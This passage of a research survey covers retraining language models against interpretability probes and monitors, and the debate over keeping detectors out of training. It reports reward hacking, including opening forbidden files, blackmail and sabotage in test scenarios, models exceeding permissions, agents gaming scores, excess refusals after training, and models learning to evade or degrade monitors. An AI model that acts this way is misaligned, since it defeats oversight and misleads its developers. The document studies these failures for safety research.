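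A developer can apply the penalty directly to the activations or only through the reward. Let τ be a text that the model writes with probability π(τ). The gradient of the expected score has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}[s(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\, s(\tau)]$$

The left-hand term makes high-scoring texts less likely. The right-hand term changes the activations that go with a given text, so it can lower the score even if the model writes the same text. If the developer treats the score as a fixed number and subtracts it from the reward, only the left-hand term remains.

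### Goodfire's experiments

Fel and most of his co-authors work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Two months earlier, the company's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) had introduced probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking in the models' activations by comparing activations on simple synthetic code examples. It reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three large open models and three common benchmarks. Those figures include some fairly mild conduct, such as copying a remembered solution, as well as outright cheating.

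Fel and colleagues then used such directions in training. Their main test used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, which had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A separate file gave the exact number, but the instructions told the model not to open it. The model made 32 attempts at a time, and the team lowered the reward of attempts that scored high on the probe relative to the rest:

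$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,\frac{M_i - \bar{M}}{\sigma_M}$$

*M* is an attempt's highest probe score, and $\bar{M}$ and $\sigma_M$ are the average and standard deviation for the group.

Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts to opening it every time. With a penalty on the real probe's direction, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without it. Penalizing a random direction didn't prevent the increase, so the real probe's effect can't come just from adding noise to the reward. Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three training runs, perhaps because it removes the reward for those attempts but doesn't penalize them.

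The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the models had not trained on. The model from ordinary training opened a forbidden file of solutions in 99% of these puzzles, while the models trained with the penalty did so in at most 0.4%. But "honest" meant only that the model hadn't opened the file. In the number puzzles, the target was always the lowest value in the range, so a model could get a perfect score by learning that pattern and still count as honest. Opening a file is also easy to detect, so a real developer could have penalized it without a probe, and the experiment is useful as a stand-in for flaws that leave no such record.

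The team also trained Mistral-7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed to avoid harmful answers. This time the internal score was the entire reward, apart from a term that kept the model close to a reference model. In both experiments, the researchers checked whether the probe still worked on the trained models:

| Accuracy of the original probe | Before training | Score used only as a reward | Gradient passed through the score |
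|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 98% | 87% to 90% | 57% |
| Harmful answers (AUROC) | 87% | 84% to 86% | 58% to 64% |

Guessing would give 50% on either measure. A further experiment suggests that the direct gradient caused the damage. The researchers started with training that reduced harmful answers without a gradient through the model's own activations. Adding a direct penalty on those activations lowered the original probe's AUROC from 82% to 67% on Mistral and from 84% to 74% on Llama.

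In a longer run on Mistral with the direct penalty, the original probe's AUROC fell to 30%, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new linear probe still reached at least 83%, so the information was still present, but in a form the old probe could no longer detect. In the file experiment, a new probe recovered 97% to 98% accuracy.

The ability to train a new probe gives an audit only limited reassurance. The researchers had labelled examples of harmful and safe answers to train on, but an auditor who suspects a disposition that has never appeared in behavior may have none. A new linear probe may also miss the information. In a small artificial network, under some schedules for updating the intervention, a linear probe could detect almost none of the forbidden information, although the network still used it nearly as well as before and a more flexible probe found it.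 Fel and colleagues don't claim to have listed every form this can take.

Protecting the detector doesn't guarantee good behavior either. When the researchers computed the reward from a frozen copy of the original model, the score for harmful answers fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models refused 14% to 20% of harmless requests. With much longer training, the models produced long moralizing passages or repeated the same refusal, and the frozen copy scored both as harmless. Each harmfulness result comes from a single training run.

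These experiments covered cheating, harmful answers and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. They didn't test whether training a model against a deception probe makes it honest. Fel and colleagues cite earlier work by Cundy and Gleave, where preference training with lie detectors could produce either honesty or evasion of the detectors. The Goodfire results suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether gradients pass through the detector and how long training lasts, but different conditions may matter for deception.

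The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire expects concepts to be easier to read in larger models, which would benefit it commercially because it rents its tools to other AI companies. Booth's article appeared in TIME, which had exclusive early access to the paper. Booth discloses that Goodfire's investors include Salesforce, whose chief executive owns the magazine. He also quotes Naomi Saphra, a Boston University researcher, as saying the technique "could be a breakthrough". Saphra is not an author of the paper, but its acknowledgments credit her with commenting on the manuscript.

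### Penalizing the use of a concept

A developer may want a model to recognize something without acting on it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its recommendation shouldn't depend on it. Let *v* be a direction of length one for the concept, and let *g* be the gradient of the model's recommendation score with respect to the activation. One of the penalties that Fel and colleagues tested is

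$$\big[(g \cdot v)(h \cdot v)\big]^2$$

The penalty is zero if changing the activation slightly along *v* doesn't affect the score. It is also zero if *h* · *v* is zero, so training can eliminate the penalty by removing the concept from the layer. That happened in some of the team's experiments with image classifiers. An auditor could then lose a useful reading of the concept, even though the training wasn't meant to remove it.

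The team applied this penalty to OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The model's normal training includes direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. DPO had made the model much more likely to change its answer when a user objected. With the penalty, the model gained nearly all of the usual benefits of DPO without becoming more sycophantic. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy (its AUROC fell from 98% to 93%), but a new probe still detected it perfectly. Several other versions of the penalty failed in this setting.

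*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) takes a different approach and rewards a model when its written reasoning agrees with a probe's reading of how it solved the task. If the agreement is worth λ, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{written reasoning matches the probe}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A model that takes a shortcut can earn the extra reward by admitting it. However, training can also produce agreement by changing the activations to fit a false account, so the probe is still under pressure.

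### Training on examples of the flaw

Supervised training on examples doesn't involve the detector at all. The developer collects prompts that could bring out the flaw, writes a good response *y* to each, and makes those responses more likely:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

This loss measures errors only on the prompts in the training set. Any improvement elsewhere depends on how the model generalizes. For example, safety training that never included the trigger failed to remove the sleeper agents' backdoors. The model could also learn to recognize the kind of situation in the examples and behave well only in those situations. If the developer tests it on similar situations, the measured rate of misbehavior will fall even though the rate elsewhere hasn't changed.

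Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to stop its models from blackmailing people in simulated tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which an assistant could have misbehaved but didn't. Its rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

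The researchers then generated new responses under instructions to think about ethics and act openly, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every example, but was more likely to explain why. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

Only 3 million tokens of a very different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same improvement. The post's introduction rounds this result to zero. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Claude normally rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate rose to 19%.

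The difference between the datasets matters most in tests that don't resemble the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on near-copies of the test scenarios did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on near-copies of the test. The experimental model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment.

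This helps an auditor who has identified a general tendency but not its exact trigger, because useful training examples may not need to include the trigger. But Anthropic already had a test that reliably produced the behavior, and could use it to choose among many datasets. A developer would have no such test for a disposition that hasn't yet shown in behavior. Anthropic later explored other simulated settings and found new failures, including agents that altered records and one that hid a change to some code. Progress on blackmail was therefore a poor guide to how agents would behave in other settings.

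The evidence that these models improved is also behavioral, so it doesn't show whether the training changed how they reason about ethics in general or something narrower. The Jacobian lens research's ablation test on Claude Haiku 4.5's ethical reflections would be one way to investigate this.

### Repairing the data or the reward

Developers can also change the training examples or reward that taught the model the flaw, then train again, ideally from a version of the model that never learned it. If they only continue training the flawed model on better data, the flaw may remain, as it did in the sleeper agents. Removing training examples can also remove useful skills they taught.

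Sometimes the cause is easy to identify, as with the mistranslated examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. Blackmail seems to have resulted from a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which was nearly all chat and included no cases of the model using tools to act for itself. Kutasov and colleagues reached this conclusion after considering whether training had encouraged the behavior. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction and other text. In one of the test scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

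To fill the gap, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model still improved slightly faster on the misalignment tests. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

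Such broad data can change much more than the flaw the audit found. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not fully adopted the Claude character. An auditor who asked only about Claude's values could therefore judge the model too favorably.

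When the reward is at fault, developers can use a detector to find the problem without adding it to the loss. Goodfire proposes using its reward-hacking probes to find broken exercises and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, so that developers can fix them before training continues. This would remove the incentive to cheat, which the penalty leaves in place, but it won't help if nobody can write a reward that excludes the shortcut.

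Developers can also use internal directions to screen training data. A persona vector is the direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers can find it with the same subtraction of averages that gives a simple probe. A developer can then run the model on each training example, compute *h* · *v*, where *v* is the persona vector, and remove the examples with the highest scores.

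Fel and colleagues tried this with their sycophancy vector on OLMo 3's preference data, but removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly. A language model classified less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, and more of these replies were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. The examples that activated the vector most strongly looked much like those that activated a random direction.

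The cause may lie in a difference between the two sets of answers that no single pair reveals. Most of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic. Suppose each of *n* pairs pushes the model by a tiny amount ε towards sycophancy. A filter that removes pairs above some threshold τ will keep them all if ε is less than τ, but together they still push the model by

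$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon = n\varepsilon$$

With hundreds of thousands of pairs, the total effect could be large. Screening works best when a few bad examples cause most of the damage, so the developer might have to change how they generate the answers instead.

### Steering during training

In preventative steering, the developer adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, and stops adding it when training ends. The idea is that if steering already supplies the trait, training will shift the weights less toward producing it.

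Suppose the training data call for a component of size *d* along the trait's direction. The weights produce *m*, and steering adds α. Training then minimizes

$$(m + \alpha - d)^2$$

and settles at *m* = *d* − α. Without steering, it would have settled at *m* = *d*. When the developer switches the steering off, the model has less of the trait, and if α is larger than *d*, it ends up with the opposite tendency.

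The vector may also overlap with other traits. If *u* is the direction for refusing harmful requests, shifting the weights' contribution by −α*v* changes its component along *u* by

$$-\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$$

This is zero only if the directions are perpendicular. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested for such effects because earlier studies of the method had measured only whether models kept their general abilities. They trained three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination, and tried a range of steering strengths.

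Even the strongest steering only partly prevented the models from learning the traits. Without steering, the trained models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they had learned, and with the strongest steering they still scored 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. Steering against hallucination also reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B. Most of this drop appeared at steering strengths that barely reduced hallucination.

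Not all the side effects were welcome. When the team steered against sycophancy, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9% for Llama, although the same model complied with slightly fewer unsafe requests on another test. General knowledge scores hardly moved in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences are doubtful. Training on the hallucination data had itself weakened the models' refusals, so steering may mostly have undone that damage.

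Preventative steering worked moderately well against OLMo 3's sycophancy in Goodfire's tests, though less well than the penalty on using the concept. Its main advantage over screening is that nobody has to find the examples that cause the behavior. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering in reinforcement learning to give the training more varied behavior to work with. It also notes that steering can be very sensitive to the choice of vector, layer and strength.

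After such training, a developer would want to know whether the vector still measures the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early versions of Apertus-8B generally still steered the finished chat model, although early vectors for "evil" had almost no effect on it. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary training, but that training was not aimed at the vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a model's map of traits survives fine-tuning. It also reports that researchers recovered a direction by borrowing it from a related model after the standard method had failed to find it. Failing to find a vector after retraining therefore doesn't show that the trait is gone.

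### Checking that the flaw has gone

AI agents can now do much of the work of designing corrective training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out, with about half an hour of training for each attempt. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

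$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

If a model's score rises from 60% to 80%, for instance, training has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. They couldn't see the test questions, and the evaluator rejected methods that significantly reduced performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

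The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gain persisted when the same methods were applied to models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri, the automated system that looks for misconduct in long conversations, found less of the target behavior in almost every comparison. The agents beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures that had human submissions, though the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

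"Mitigate" is the right word because the improvement was sometimes small. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The unseen benchmark was not entirely independent, because Chen and colleagues used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Petri is the better check because they didn't use its results to select anything in the main experiments.

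All of these checks measure behavior. They make it unlikely that the agents merely taught a model to pass one benchmark, and the researchers found that optimizing a single benchmark did not generalize. But the checks can't distinguish a model that has lost a disposition from one that no longer shows it in situations like the ones tested. Some of the successful methods for jailbreaks edited the model's internal direction for refusal, so it would have been natural to examine the activations too.

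In an early experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, the result is weaker evidence of real improvement. The researchers did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one obvious way the score could be misleading.

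The agents sometimes cheated too. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and most of those 39 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even honest agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, because much alignment research is hard to supervise. Developers could then become confident in a model that is still misaligned.

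Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that researchers can already measure. Unknown or rare failures have no benchmark for an agent to improve on. They suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, but an audit that finds a disposition the model hasn't yet shown in its behavior may not produce any examples.

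## Should the detector be kept out of training?

When a developer retrains a model to remove a flaw and then audits it again, how much a clean result means depends on whether the retraining used the detector. Some people think retraining should never use it. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final outputs, and never on the methods they use to inspect how it produced them. Otherwise, he expects the model to learn to defeat the inspection, leaving developers unable to see its reasoning when they most need to.

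### What a pass is worth

Matt MacDermott gave a more precise version of this argument in 2025, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes in its survey of the debate. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the goals its developer intends, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. Another 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. By Bayes' rule,

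$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

A developer who discards every model that fails and trains a new one from another idea therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

Now suppose the developer adds a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so a misaligned model that fails could pass after a tiny change to its weights and still be misaligned. Training would probably make that change. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay near 10%. MacDermott doesn't claim to have proved this, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

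He compares the difference to two ways of looking for a French speaker to give a million pounds to. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but putting up a poster that announces the sentence and the prize will probably attract someone who has just looked up the translation.

MacDermott concedes that his numbers may be too optimistic. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%, even when the detector is kept out of training.

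The 50% figure also depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that 20% of the ideas work, or so hard that none do. On average, 10% still work. But a developer who keeps going until a model passes will get a pass in both cases, and in the hard case that model is certainly misaligned. The chance of ending up with an aligned model is now

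$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} + \frac{1}{2} \times 0 \approx 0.35$$

Starting again is also expensive. In the original example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average.

### Retraining a model that has failed

In practice, a developer is more likely to repair a model than to throw it away. Suppose a fix makes a share *a* of the models that fail an audit aligned, and leaves a share *h* misaligned but undetected. The rest still fail. If aligned models and models with hidden flaws always pass the next audit, then

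$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a}{a+h}$$

If a fix aligns 30% of models (*a* = 0.3) and leaves another 30% misaligned but undetected (*h* = 0.3), 60% of the repaired models pass the audit, and a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If a second fix has the same *a* but an *h* of only 0.03, 33% pass, and the chance rises to about 91%. A developer who judged fixes by how often they led to a clean audit would choose the first fix, even though the second aligns just as many models and leaves fewer with undetected misalignment.

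These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows *h* for a real fix. The audit can't measure it, since *h* counts the models that the audit misses. Goodfire's experiments suggest that *h* is larger when gradients pass through the detector, and Anthropic's blackmail research suggests that it is also larger when a model is trained on near-copies of a test. Repairing the data or reward that caused the flaw should keep *h* smaller. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes having a language model describe the misbehavior in general terms, then training the misbehaving model on a principle that rules out that misbehavior, including versions that are harder to detect. That seems safer than penalizing each detected case, but the post doesn't test it.

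### Repeated audits as selection

Even if no gradient passes through the detector, a developer can still select for models that evade it. Take a flaw that none of the available fixes removes, so *a* is zero, and suppose each attempt has a 3% chance of hiding it. A developer who returns to the flawed model and tries up to *k* different fixes, stopping at the first clean audit, ends up with a hidden flaw with probability

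$$1 - (1-h)^k$$

For *k* = 20, this is about 46%. Each audit may have been fair, but the developer kept the only result that looked good. Similarly, some of the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied resubmitted unchanged methods to try to get a higher score by chance.

Anthropic measured how much such a search can achieve as part of its *Alignment Risk Update*. It uses a monitor to detect reward hacking during training. Researchers took transcripts that the monitor reliably flagged and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them to look less suspicious. With a single attempt, the model never got a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. When it had up to ten rounds, with five versions in each, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold without any change to weights. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically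 hard on the monitor because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

Selecting by hand is still much weaker than gradient descent. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so twenty verdicts give a developer at most twenty bits, whereas a gradient specifies a change to every weight at every step. MacDermott points out that machine-learning engineers routinely train models on one dataset and choose between them using another. They can overfit the second dataset too, but in his view this causes far less trouble than overfitting the training data. An audit report that describes which activations looked suspicious, and where, gives the developer much more information than a verdict does, and so more ways to overfit.

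A harder problem is that the developer can't easily learn from mistakes. Engineers usually improve a design by seeing which versions fail, but after a fix that only hides a flaw, the next audit looks the same as it would if the flaw were gone.

### The case for training on some detectors

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a ban on using internals in training would be premature. He argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the technique could plausibly be very useful for safety, and that researchers should find out whether it is. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he also points out that all training relies on proxies for what developers want. A high rating from a person or another AI model, for example, is only a sign that an answer is good. Nanda sees no basic reason why developers should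 be free to train on behavior but not on internals. Some aims may also be easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching.

MacDermott's example allows for this view. In it, aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones, so a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by nine. Training on a detector can bring that factor down to 1, which makes the detector useless as a test. But it may also raise the share of models that are aligned, and in MacDermott's example a developer would do better to train on the test if that share rose above 50%. The developer would then have no working test to confirm the increase.

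A developer with several detectors could train on some and keep the others for testing. The table gives an example with two detectors that each pass 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The example assumes training on one detector makes it useless as a test but raises the share of the developer's new models that are aligned from 10% to 30%. The developer trains new models until one passes every detector not used in training.

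| How the developer uses the detectors | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average number of training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both for testing, and their errors are independent | 90% | 11 |
| Trains on one, and the other works as well as before | 79% | 3 |
| Trains on one, and the other now passes 45% of misaligned models | 46% | 2 |

Using some detectors in training and keeping others for the audit saves many training runs and only modestly reduces confidence in the result, provided that training on the first group doesn't make the second less reliable. If it does, the model will pass the audit even sooner, and the developer could easily mistake this for progress.

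Some evidence suggests that a combination of detectors can be hard to evade. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide vulnerabilities in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its written reasoning to devise subtler vulnerabilities. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the code was harmless. Against both monitors at once, the model could not use its reasoning to do better without giving itself away. The post also cites research on lie detectors that read activations, in which strong detectors tended to produce honesty and weak ones evasion.

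Bronson Schoen, whose exchange with Nanda appears in the same post, replies that developers need at least one detector that training hasn't compromised. If they train only on behavior, they can still check the model's written reasoning and, if that fails, its activations. If they train on activations and the bad behavior disappears, the activations may have become misleading, and developers have no other check to fall back on. He also worries that companies will assume a useful method is safe until someone proves it causes obfuscation.

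Nanda answers that developers can read model internals with more than one kind of detector. If linear probes stop working, more flexible probes or activation oracles may still work. He is more worried about training that refits the probe every hundred steps or so, because this would probably teach the model to represent the concept in ways that probes can't easily read. If the probe stays frozen during training, a developer can probably fit a new one afterward, as Goodfire's researchers usually could.

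### Do detectors fail together?

AuditBench could help settle some of this because its 56 models have known hidden behaviors. Researchers could choose one detection method, train the models against it, and measure how much less often each planted behavior appears. They could then test whether the other methods had become worse at detecting the behavior where it remained. They could also estimate *a* and *h*, at least for planted flaws, by sorting the retrained models into those that no longer had the flaw, those that hid it, and those that still failed.

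Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Anyone who runs it will have to choose the models carefully, because white-box tools barely helped with the hardest ones, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

The closest published work is *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where it could cheat by writing code for the one test it could see. The model earned a point for passing the test and lost up to λ points (λ was usually 1) if a detector rated its answer as suspicious. In each run, they trained against one detector and used the rest to check the result. The detectors were two linear probes and two language-model monitors, one weak (Claude Haiku 3) and one strong (DeepSeek-chat). Each monitor had one version that was given only the answer and another that was also given the reasoning.

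The study separates two ways a detector can fail. A model evades a detector if its cheating looks less suspicious than it used to. The detector has degraded if it has become worse at telling cheating from honest work, which the researchers measure as

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheating}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average suspicion score for each kind of answer and σ is the typical spread of the scores. If both averages fall by the same amount, cheating answers can score below the old threshold even though *d*′ hasn't changed, and the developer can repair the detector by lowering the threshold. Evasion tended to transfer between detectors more than degradation did, which is mildly encouraging.

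Training against one detector could also weaken others. Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse, perhaps even more so than the other probe, and training against a weak monitor seemed to damage the probes. Training against the strong monitor, which the model rarely evaded, improved most other detectors.

One run shows how a detector can fail without anyone training against it. While learning to fool the weak monitor that read its reasoning, the model began writing hundreds of times that its code was perfect, whether or not the solution cheated. The strong monitor, which also read the reasoning, began rating both kinds of solution as suspicious, and its AUROC fell from 99.6% to 81%. The probes could no longer distinguish honest solutions from cheating ones, so they would have been useless to a developer who had kept them for a final check.

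The researchers caution that they used one small model, one kind of task and often only a few runs per condition, so the individual comparisons could easily change. Their probes read the model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, which protected them from the changes in how the trained model represents concepts that damaged Goodfire's probes. A white-box audit that reads the trained model's own activations could therefore perform worse than these results suggest.

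Even training only on final answers can make a detector less reliable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and make its written reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training can reinforce such reasoning even if the monitor never sees it. The paper introduces a mitigation for each effect. Its results concern text, but the same kind of generalization could plausibly affect activations.

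The Aether researchers recommend against relying on a held-out detector without some reason to think it will survive training. Checking it several times during a run would help, because the detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually. But if the developer changes the training in response to these checks, the detector is no longer really held out.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, says the company doesn't train against monitoring of written reasoning or activations. It lists two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning had screened some training examples taken from earlier models, and a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude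 Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic thinks the error may have had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

The company acts on its audit findings, so they still influence training indirectly. It tries to limit this influence by separating three kinds of data, much as engineers do when they train and test a classifier. When an audit reveals a problem, researchers build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare fixes. They take the training examples for the fix from a different source. They don't train or iterate against the audit itself, which they keep for judging the final model. For subtle problems, they also try to find the cause before changing anything. Developing the fixes for blackmail took several months. They have left some problems alone, including whistleblowing, because they haven't studied the causes closely enough.

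Anthropic also says that after early internal users saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, it added training exercises that penalize such conduct. The exercises give no reward for completing the task, so the model should have little reason to find a more covert way to misbehave. This fits a finding by Kaufmann and colleagues, cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that training on a model's reasoning makes it harder to monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output.

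The three-way split works less well for a disposition that hasn't yet shown in behavior, because there may be no examples for the small test. Researchers might have to compare fixes using only the internal reading, and each comparison would make that reading less useful for the final audit. Even when they can build a behavioral test, they will probably audit the next model with many of the same tools, so some selection for passing those tools can build up across models. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent iteration against an evaluation can lead to overfitting, but judges the risk for Mythos Preview to be low.

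Outsiders are less confident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the errors do limited harm now because current models aren't very dangerous, but that the same carelessness could be catastrophic later. It warns that developers can accidentally optimize against a held-out measure in many ways, and that training against interpretability tools would make a model substantially harder to monitor. It also credits Anthropic for being open about the errors, which it says helps trust.

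Mowshowitz makes a related objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), his review of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. He thinks the company is too quick to dismiss Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. He argues that developers who know what an audit will measure are likely to manage that measure, even if they never train on it directly. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the same concern in a review of the report that Anthropic included in it.

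OpenAI's public position is mainly about written reasoning. The company's researchers showed in 2025 that penalizing a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions, and they proposed training only with monitors that can't see the reasoning. Redwood Research has heard that some people at OpenAI work hard to follow this proposal. Schoen, however, counts OpenAI's deliberative alignment method as an exception. It trains a model on examples of reasoning about safety rules, which shapes what the model writes before it answers. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a rule on activations like Anthropic's.

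Such a rule may not have limited developers much so far. Nanda wrote in the comments on his post that he would be very surprised if anyone used internals to train a frontier model in the near future, because it would mean rebuilding highly optimized training systems. Another commenter doubted this, at least for the later stages of training, where they thought adding such a method would be fairly straightforward.
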